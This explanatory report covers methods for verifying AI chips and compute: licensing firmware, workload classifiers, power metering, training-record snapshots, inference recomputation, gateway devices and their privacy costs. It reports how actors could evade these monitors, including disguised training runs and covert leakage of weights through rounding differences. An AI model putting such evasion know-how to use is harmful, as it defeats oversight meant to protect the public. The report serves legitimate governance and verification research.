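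Ansari based the grades on a review of published work, without testing hardware, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The grades are a good guide to what researchers have made public but could miss unpublished work inside chip companies.

CNAS was more optimistic in 2024. It said that much of the required functionality was already in wide use and that moderate development effort could probably close the remaining gaps. It identified adequate hardware security as the main challenge and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve it. Ansari uses the same estimate and adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. If companies began in January 2027, the chips would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

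CNAS and Ansari disagree less than they seem to, because CNAS emphasises the components and Ansari the complete system. O'Gara and colleagues fall between them, as they think existing components could be adapted but want extensive testing first because most were designed for different threats. Some of the same people worked on several of these papers, so the agreement among them is not fully independent. Kulp worked on both the RAND report and the workshop paper, and Petrie wrote or co-wrote the licensing design, the workshop paper and the FlexHEG reports.

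Current legislation targets the mechanisms in this range that are closest to deployment. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted by Rehman, called for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at enactment, which might include location checks but would exclude a FlexHEG.

### Chips already sold

A new security feature does not help with chips already in data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that full governance through the chip is not yet available for most hardware, and each year of delay adds more chips that lack it.

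Petrie replies that a firmware update could add licensing to chips that already have secure boot, rollback protection and suitable memory, as the H100 appears to. Governments could require the update, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. These incentives should work on a large cloud company but are much weaker against a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and good reason to keep the old firmware. The update would therefore be most useful for chips that leave the factory with it, or that a cooperative owner updates before reselling.

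Older chips also become less important over time. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years, or that owners upgrade about every two. Until the older chips wear out or are replaced, a verifier would still have to search for any hidden stock of them.

### Owners with physical access

The owner of a chip has unlimited time with it and can hire experts to attack it. Published weaknesses include firmware flaws, leaked secret keys, and exposure to physical tampering and to sabotage during manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues warn that equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper.

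How much security a chip needs depends on its owner. CNAS distinguishes owners who would spend little to defeat the security and fear discovery, those who would spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who don't care who knows. Ansari argues that for companies and criminal groups, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance, while for states it only has to leave evidence if they tamper with their own chips. Nuclear verification follows a similar principle.

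Making tampering detectable is a reasonable standard for a treaty whose members admit inspectors, because inspectors will eventually look for signs of it. It doesn't help with a smuggled chip in a country that keeps inspectors out. There the mechanism has to withstand the attack, which is much harder.

An attack that takes days of laboratory work on each chip would be impractical for a training cluster, which needs thousands of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore presents firmware features as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, without claiming perfect security. This protection fails if one discovery works on every chip of the same design, or if someone inserts a weakness at the factory. For this reason, Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage the more serious threat from states.

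### The danger of an off-switch

A mechanism that can disable chips gives power to whoever controls it. If criminals or a hostile government stole the regulator's signing key, they could issue licences to anyone. An attack that stopped the regulator from issuing licences would be worse for honest users, because their chips would shut down as their licences ran out. The regulator could also abuse the mechanism to punish a company or a country.

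Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This protects well against theft but less well against obstruction. If six of nine regulators had to sign, a thief would need six keys, but any four regulators could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, any one regulator could stop every chip.

To reduce the risk further, FlexHEG's designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, and they would publish the design for anyone to inspect. A version that only verified claims could not stop a chip.

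Openness matters partly because of the history of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to give government agencies access to encrypted phone calls. Objections about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues expect any plan to monitor AI hardware to meet similar suspicion. But chip designers may worry that publishing the mechanism would expose their intellectual property.

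### Who pays

Chip makers would have to design, test and support features that most of their customers haven't asked for. O'Gara and colleagues think the extra cost could be a small percentage of the price, since AI chips are so expensive. Operating problems may matter more. If each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster had a tamper sensor that gave one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have nearly three false alarms a day, and each could interrupt a training run. Sealed enclosures would also make cooling and repairs harder.

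CNAS proposes compensating chip makers with access to foreign markets. The Commerce Department could promise to relax certain export restrictions, or not to extend them, if companies built in specified security features. Government purchasing could help too. Rekhi, Goren and Guo report in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* that participants in a January 2026 workshop saw procurement rules as a way to lower the economic barriers to secure hardware in general.

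Export access would give chip makers a strong incentive to build these features, because the sales at stake are worth far more than the features would cost. It would also give them a reason to declare a product secure before it was. Petrie recommends that auditors and security researchers independent of the chip makers test any licensing design, since the makers may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security.

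## Can a verifier check what the chips computed?

A verifier can usually tell whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one (inference) by measuring the chip's power use, at least if the owner isn't trying to hide it. To find out which model the chip trained or ran, the verifier needs the owner's records and has to repeat part of the work to check them. Published tests show that this works well for inference. Researchers have described a method for large training runs but have not solved the problem of forged records.

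### Telling training from inference

Billing records put an upper limit on a customer's computing and show what kind of network connects its chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a customer with a very fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run, but the customer can also use the same network to run a chatbot.

A verifier can learn more by measuring the chips, because training involves extra computation. During inference, a language model processes text in a calculation called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation and works out how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training then updates those weights. For the same amount of text, training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference.

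Researchers use recordings of known jobs to build classifiers, programs that identify a new job by its resemblance to earlier ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a classifier from 2022 that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but warns that such results may not carry over to the largest commercial clusters.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. These readings contain nothing about a customer's data or model. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, and the classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It mistook about 3% of non-training samples for training. At that rate, a regulator who checked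 10,000 half-minute samples of ordinary inference would get about 300 false alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 kinds of disguise, improving the classifier after each round. It detected unfamiliar disguises 95% of the time on average, but only 43% to 87% of the time for the hardest disguises, whose designers had studied the classifier's inner workings. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that ran across several chips. That is encouraging because large training runs need thousands of chips, but the biggest machine tested had eight. The results also assume that the owner can't falsify the readings, which current chips do not guarantee.

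An auditor could avoid relying on the chip's own readings by attaching a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip draws less power because it is mostly moving data.

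Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on other disguises detected three of the four kinds at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and after they added a rule designed for that disguise, at least 98% of the time. Because the rule was designed for a known disguise, the 98% figure is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has tried yet. The experiment used one chip, and an auditor would need access to the inside of the server to install the probe.

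A single meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. The chips in a training cluster compute in step and exchange results about once a second, and power falls by roughly 30% during each exchange. Inference for many users normally has no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute recordings, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two meter readings a second.

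A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The researchers also combined a full day's recordings, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole day. At that setting, the detector still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In a small training experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model.

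These figures come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They note that legitimate work with a similar rhythm, such as answering a large batch of questions offline, could set off the alarm. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand, which an operator might install to protect the grid, could also remove the signal.

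None of these three studies recorded a real training run on thousands of chips, the case that matters most to a verifier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved problems: classifying jobs without invading customers' privacy, and doing so reliably when customers try to mislead the classifier. The newer work makes good progress on the first problem and some on the second.

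In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider classifying workloads useful but too coarse to verify most rules by itself. If an agreement required safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even a correct "training" label would not show which model was involved, how large the run was or whether anyone had tested the result. Ansari adds that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as their computing patterns converge. The distinction also matters less as developers get more capability from extra computing during inference.

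### Measuring the amount of work

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter might seem able to limit how much undeclared computing a cluster could have done. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured values from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Most of the variation came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip used for each number. They express a chip's energy use as

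total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead.

Suppose an owner declares work that fills 42% of the chip's capacity, in a format that costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The verifier has to allow for the higher cost, although the true cost may be the lower one. The difference of 1.09 picojoules, multiplied by 42%, leaves about 0.46 picojoules unexplained for every operation the chip could have performed. Uncertainty about overhead adds 0.13. If a hidden operation costs as little as 0.51 picojoules, the unexplained energy could pay for

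(0.46 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

hidden operations for each operation of capacity. The result can exceed 1 because the researchers measure capacity in the declared number format, and some other formats run faster.

The meter alone would therefore rule out very little. The 1.16 figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the owner at once, which may be impossible in practice. However, a schedule the researchers constructed would still hide at least 0.41.

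A power meter limits hidden work much more tightly if the verifier can also re-run the owner's declared work and measure how much power it uses. Under the most restrictive conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden share fell to 0.059. They measured single chips, but if the same share applied to a cluster of 10,000 H100s, it would equal 590 chips running at full speed. Those chips would take about 196 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, compared with 29 days for the whole cluster at 40% utilisation.

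### Checking a declared training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check a developer's account of its training without repeating all of it. Chinchilla, in the title, is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022. The proposal relies on hashes, digital fingerprints like those that chips use to report their software. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data behind it. The procedure has five steps:

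1. At random moments, the firmware on each AI chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The owner keeps this snapshot, and the chip stores its hash.
2. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals, known as checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of the record, so it can't change the record later.
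3. The verifier chooses chips at random and inspects them. An inspector confirms the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. The developer identifies the training record behind each snapshot. The verifier picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one in each pair and re-runs the training up to the later one. The new weights should match the recorded ones within a small tolerance.
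5. If the record passes, the verifier uses it to check the rule, which might concern the total FLOP, the training data or the finished model's score on a test.

One snapshot is enough to expose a forbidden run, so the inspector needs to find only one of the chips that took part. By Shavit's figures, a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, spread over a year to involve as few chips as possible, would occupy 314 H100s at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 0.31% chance of belonging to the run.

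Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in the run has a 95% chance of having taken one in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.298% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that n inspections all miss it is

(1 − 0.00298)^n.

This falls to 10% when n is 771, so the verifier would need 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month, to have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end. The table gives Shavit's results for runs of other sizes. The last two models are projections. A dash means that the developer doesn't have enough chips to complete the run in a year.

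| Training run | Total FLOP | Inspections a year among 1,000 chips | Among 100,000 chips | Among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Larger Chinchilla | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Much larger Chinchilla | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to catch this way because they involve so many chips, but to find a run the size of GPT-3 among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine nearly a quarter of them in a year. The calculation also applies only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation. To catch a run at 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to plan for a run half that size and make about twice as many inspections.

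Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could cover the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, but at the recent pace of chip sales, the real stock has probably passed that already. The number of inspectors needed would grow in proportion to the stock, unless the FLOP limit rose too.

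The inspections depend on firmware that can recognise model weights in memory and that the owner can't alter. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the firmware to identify which jobs it should record. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt, and an exempt chip would be an obvious place to hide a training run. The newer classifiers might help identify the jobs to record.

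Forged records are a harder problem. The idea of re-running short segments comes from "proof of learning", a method developers can use to show that they trained a model themselves. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. The opponent in Shavit's version is stronger, because the developer knows the true record and may be willing to use more computing power for a forgery than for the original run.

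Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is difficult when a model generates some of its own data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged records as an open research problem. Neither paper reports a trial on a large training run.

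The amount of computing needed looks manageable if a small sample is enough. Re-running 1% of a 10^25 FLOP training run would take 100 H100s about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The developer would also have to store checkpoints that may take up terabytes each. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%, but nobody can say how large the sample must be until there is a dependable test for forgeries.

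### Recomputing a model's answers

Inference is easier to check because each answer is a small, separate piece of work. A verifier with a copy of the model can ask it the same question and compare the two answers. The answers will often differ slightly even if everyone is honest.

The differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. AI chips work with more digits than this, but their totals still vary slightly with the order in which they add numbers, and that order can depend on how many other users' questions they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, with random choice switched off, received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

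DiFR is a method for separating these harmless differences from real ones. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then usually adds random noise to these scores so that answers vary, and chooses the token with the highest total. A starting number called a seed determines the noise. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token.

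The verifier runs the question and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

gap = highest total in the verifier's calculation − total for the token the provider reported.

The gap is zero when the provider and the verifier choose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time in the tests. Small gaps usually come from rounding. Larger or more frequent gaps suggest that the provider used a different model or different settings, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

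To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that cut costs by storing the model's weights as 4-bit numbers, which makes the model less precise. After 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words, DiFR separated this provider's answers from an honest provider's almost perfectly. It was worse at detecting subtle changes when the rules allowed several types of chip. When one model ran on both A100s and H200s, an honest provider's answers varied enough to hide a small change in the amount of noise. A verifier could make the check more sensitive by requiring everyone to use the same hardware, but that would be hard to impose on rival countries.

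Checking the answers takes less computing than producing them. The verifier already has each complete answer and can process all its tokens together, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them one by one. The provider does no extra computing.

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check the work without repeating it. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals none of the data involved. Producing such a proof still takes too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one 2024 system would need 41 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model of modest size.

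### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Recomputing a sample can show that the declared answers are genuine, but a provider could leave other work out of its declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. The provider could still run a secret job, but would have trouble getting the results out without leaving a trace.

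Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every connection between the cluster and the outside world. In the main version, it comes just after the point where incoming internet traffic is decrypted, and before the internal network that leads to the chips. Guards and inspections would have to ensure that the cluster had no other outside connection.

The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a secret message, such as spare fields in the address label, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. It also hashes the contents. Only the hashes go to the verifier, while the owner stores the data.

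The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the owner to produce the matching data for checking. If one record in 1,000 were false, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there were. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare violations. If only 3,200 of a billion records were false, the same sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

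Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

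Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built hardware that cleans packets at that speed, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

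The largest problem they leave open comes from the rounding differences in inference. If a check tolerates small differences, an owner can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way after the best available checks. That is tiny for one answer, but a cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be leaked in less than three days.

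Exact reproducibility would close this gap, and it is getting easier. In April 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released software that produces identical results regardless of how the chips group users' questions, apparently with little loss of speed. The verifier would still need the same type of chip or an exact simulation of it, and a detailed log of how the owner ran the model.

The device also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, and it doesn't record traffic that stays inside the cluster. To check that internal traffic, Baker and colleagues suggest recording a sample of what passes between servers or individual chips and comparing it with what the declared job should produce. This could reveal a secret training run in progress. But the most thorough version would require new designs for some of the fastest and most closely guarded hardware in the cluster, and the verifier would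 need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

### A neutral place to run the checks

A developer won't hand its model and training data to a rival, and a verifier won't trust a check that the developer runs alone. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips with no outside connection. The developer would load the full record onto the cluster, which would confirm that the record matched the hashes the verifier already held. The cluster would then re-run the chosen segments, check the result against the rule and report only whether the record had passed.

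Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of such a facility. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers so that the developer couldn't rig the outcome. To try to protect its trade secrets, the developer would supervise the work and control everything that left the building. It could limit how much data went out, check that departing staff weren't carrying storage devices and, if necessary, shield the room against radio signals.

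Each choice of chips for the check has a drawback. The developer's own type of chip would reproduce its work most closely, but a verifier that doesn't trust the manufacturer might worry that the chip contains a hidden function that falsifies the check. The developer could instead convert its software to run on the verifier's chips, but different hardware would probably increase the rounding differences. Simulating the developer's chips in software would avoid both problems, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. At that rate, simulating one second of a chip's work would take nearly three hours on comparable hardware.

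*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes repeating each check on several simple computers from different supply chains and comparing the results. It aims to keep the system's cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, to make it acceptable. Nobody has yet built a facility that could test these targets. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the infrastructure that still needs work.

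The two sides would also need to agree in advance on what to do when a check failed. A mismatch could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a computer's memory. If the verifier treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if the owner could blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks would deter nobody. The draft recommends testing the system first to learn what its usual false alarms look like, then following a fixed series of steps in which the owner discloses more until the cause is clear.

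### From the computation to the danger

Suppose all of this worked, and a verifier confirmed that a developer had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^26. The developer would have obeyed the rule on the chips the verifier knew about, but could have done other work on an undeclared cluster. The verifier still wouldn't know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to prevent the harm that led governments to adopt it.

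Shavit noted that researchers could not reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of computing used to train it, and that a helpful model and a harmful one may need the same hardware and differ only in code and data. A verified training record would help because it includes the finished model. The neutral facility could then run agreed safety tests on that exact model, so the developer couldn't substitute a safer one, though the conclusion would still depend on the quality of the tests.

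The model can also change after the tests. Further training on a small amount of new data can give it dangerous abilities, and may take too little computing for any of these checks to detect. A developer could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which the working draft describes as the hardest violation to catch. The computation would match the declaration exactly, so the verifier would have to examine users' requests and the model's answers.

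## What would verification reveal about customers and trade secrets?

A location check reveals little more than the rough region a chip is in. Checking how a developer trained a model is far more intrusive, because a person or machine has to read the training data and the model's weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have proposed several ways for a verifier to get an answer without seeing the underlying data. Companies already use one of these, confidential computing, to protect users' conversations with chatbots, but nobody has shown that any of them works for a large training run.

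### What each check discloses

A company often sees the data first. A cloud provider, chip maker or certified auditor may collect it and pass only a result to the government. The table shows what whoever sees the data first would learn.

| Check | What the verifier or intermediary learns | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's reply | Which chip answered, when, and roughly where it is | Chip owners |
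| Chip registry | Site addresses, owners and numbers of chips | Chip owners, and states with secret sites |
| Customer check | Names, ownership, payment details and IP addresses | Business customers and the individuals behind them |
| Bills and chip readings | Hours of use, power, volume of network traffic, and probably whether the job is training | Business customers and model developers |
| Recording a cluster's traffic | Timing and volume, plus the contents of any record the verifier opens | Users and model developers |
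| Re-running part of a training run | Training data, settings and weights | Model developers, and people whose data they used |
| Auditing a chip's security | Circuit designs and firmware code | Chip makers |

Most of these checks reveal little about private individuals. A chip's location reveals less about a person than a phone's does, because the chip stays in a data-centre rack and thousands of people may be using it at once. Personal information appears mainly in customer checks, which collect owners' names, and in records of what users typed.

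Some data-centre addresses are more sensitive than others. Epoch AI has already located 99 large data centres from public evidence, so a registry would add little about those, but it would add much more about a small military facility. A complete registry would also show each country's total computing capacity, including whatever its intelligence services use.

Companies have more reason to worry about disclosing their hours of use. Suppose a developer that normally rents 2,000 H100s rents 20,000 for two months. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rival with the billing records could guess that a new model was coming and how large it might be.

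### What Nvidia's monitoring tool collects

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to use, collects much more than location data. According to Nvidia (2026), the program that customers install on each server monitors the chips' power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory, the server's disk and network use, and its containers (packaged programs). Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says the service graphs these readings for each machine and keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes that period.

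The readings go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its condition, and cannot change the machine's configuration. The company has published the agent's code so that customers can check this. A separate test of each chip's firmware returns only a pass or a fail, though it doesn't work on the H100 generation.

Machine readings can reveal what kind of work a customer is doing, even without the customer's prompts or weights. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training from similar readings. Nvidia doesn't advertise using its data this way, and less frequent readings would reveal less. A supplier that can see utilisation also knows which customers are short of chips, which is useful when setting prices. Customers can learn from the agent's code what data leaves their machines, but not what Nvidia does with it.

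### Collecting less and sharing less

The simplest protection is to collect less precise data. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, puts the accuracy of a ping-based check at about 50 miles (80 km). A circle of that radius covers some 20,000 square kilometres, enough to hide which building a chip is in. That accuracy looks optimistic, because to place a chip within 80 km the verifier needs a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Most real checks would be less precise and therefore more private.

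Someone can still work out an exact location by combining an approximate one with other data. If the approximate area contains only one data centre with Nvidia chips, the verifier knows which building the chips are in. Frequent checks also show when a whole group of chips goes offline, whereas monthly checks would hide most of these interruptions.

Another protection is to keep the data away from the government. The Action Fund writes that under the Act "the data stays with companies unless there's a problem to report." CSET would instead have a certified third party run the servers. A third party has less commercial interest in the data than a chip maker does, but it would hold records from many competing companies in one place.

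Neither arrangement guarantees that the data stays where it is. The June 2026 text of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary demand location data, so the data would stay with companies only as long as the Secretary did not ask for it.

### Checking data without reading it

A verifier of workloads could receive hashes and see the contents of only a random sample of records, as in Cankaya and colleagues' design for network traffic. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a similar log of jobs, in which each entry is a claim about which model a server ran, on what data, at what time and with what output.

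If the verifier opened 3,200 of a billion entries, each entry would have about a 1 in 312,500 chance of being opened. The verifier can use the same sample size for a longer log, so a busier service exposes a smaller share of its users.

The unopened entries still show how many jobs the operator ran and when. Hashes also protect short, predictable messages poorly, because anyone can hash likely guesses and look for a match. The standard remedy is to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Opened entries are a bigger problem, since they may contain real conversations. They could be checked inside a sealed facility like the one Baker and colleagues describe, but nobody has built one.

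Confidential computing, which uses a protected area of a chip to hide data from the machine's operator, can reduce the need for anyone to read the data. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run AI services this way. The user's app requests a signed report of the server's software, checks it and then opens an encrypted connection to the protected area. An auditor could request the same report without seeing any user's data, then examine the software to confirm, for example, that every message passes through a safety filter. Gloria Z adds that such audits could show that a government wasn't misusing AI for surveillance.

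This method can also leak information, because an observer who knows when a person sent a request may be able to identify that person's traffic by looking for matching activity on the server. Performance counters, which record how a chip is working, pose a harder problem. Verifiers want to use them to compare declared work with actual activity, but researchers have shown that they can reveal secrets from inside the protected area. A monthly total should reveal less than a detailed record, but it would also be less useful for finding hidden work.

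The auditor also has to understand the software, which AI companies often keep secret. Gloria Z leaves open whether an audit can work without seeing the proprietary parts. Weights may be easier to hide than the software, because an auditor can follow how the software multiplies and adds these numbers without knowing their values.

A valid report covers only one protected area, so an operator could set up another on the same machine for undeclared work. Gloria Z roughly calculates that 1% of a 10,000-chip cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. The auditor must also trust the chip maker, because anyone with access to the maker's keys could produce false reports. Confidential computing is therefore better at protecting users from a cloud company than at proving to a suspicious government that the company has declared everything.

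Zero-knowledge proofs would disclose the least, but Gloria Z says they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Karvonen and colleagues cite a source in which proving a single chatbot answer would take 41 days. If the chatbot took 20 seconds to write that answer, the proof would take about 177,000 times as long. Simple facts take much less computation to prove, and Gloria Z suggests that users could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove their age to an AI service without revealing who they are.

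### The Clipper chip comparison

Opponents of chip tracking often compare it to the Clipper chip, the phone-encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat this arrangement and still encrypt their calls.

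Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the Clipper chip created central weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and that just knowing about the backdoor made people trust their systems less. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Tech Policy Press opposes location tracking on related grounds, warning that attackers could target the tracking system itself and that it might broadcast sensitive locations.

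The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that ping-based location checks differ from Clipper in three ways: they can't read a chip's data, they need no new hardware, and companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper used a secret algorithm. The first difference matters most. Someone who stole Clipper keys could have listened to private calls, but a stolen location key would let the thief fake a chip's location, which would defeat the check without exposing the customer's work.

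The supporters' other two points are weaker. Software is easier to remove than a circuit, but it is also easier to extend, and an update could add utilisation to a tool that at first reported only location. Openness helps only if customers can object to what they see. Clipper was voluntary, whereas the Chip Security Act would be compulsory for exporters. Exporters could choose audits or company certifications instead of pings, but an auditor who visits a data centre may learn more about it than pings to a distant server would reveal.

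In the same statement, Nvidia accepts that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The Action Fund quotes this sentence to support location checks but leaves out "optional". The omission hides the main dispute, which is whether the user may refuse.

The Action Fund also argues that operators already collect power and temperature data that is far more revealing than a location. This is true, but an operator reading its own meters isn't disclosing anything to an outsider. The fear of surveillance is a weak objection to a ping that reveals only location, but a stronger one to a tool that also sends a customer's detailed readings to the supplier.

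Some critics of ping-based location checks propose alternatives that would reveal much more about customers. Tech Policy Press recommends monitoring who acquires advanced chips and how they use them, and monitoring cloud infrastructure more closely. These measures might catch misuse that a location check would miss.

### China's complaint and Nvidia's change of position

The dispute over backdoors became international on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

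According to TRT World, the regulator said serious security problems had come to light and cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It gave two grounds for concern: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* identifies the lawmakers' proposal as the Chip Security Act. Neither ground is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

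Nvidia immediately denied the allegation. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). In its longer statement that August, Nvidia added that chips should never have kill switches or backdoors, and criticised American policymakers who wanted to require them.

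When Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, the company emphasised that the service was optional and that customers would install it themselves. It repeated that its chips had no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. But Tom's Hardware noted that the software could detect where the chips were.

The service became mandatory for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026. These companies can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to Jensen Huang and the board. Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia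 was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government to address smuggling.

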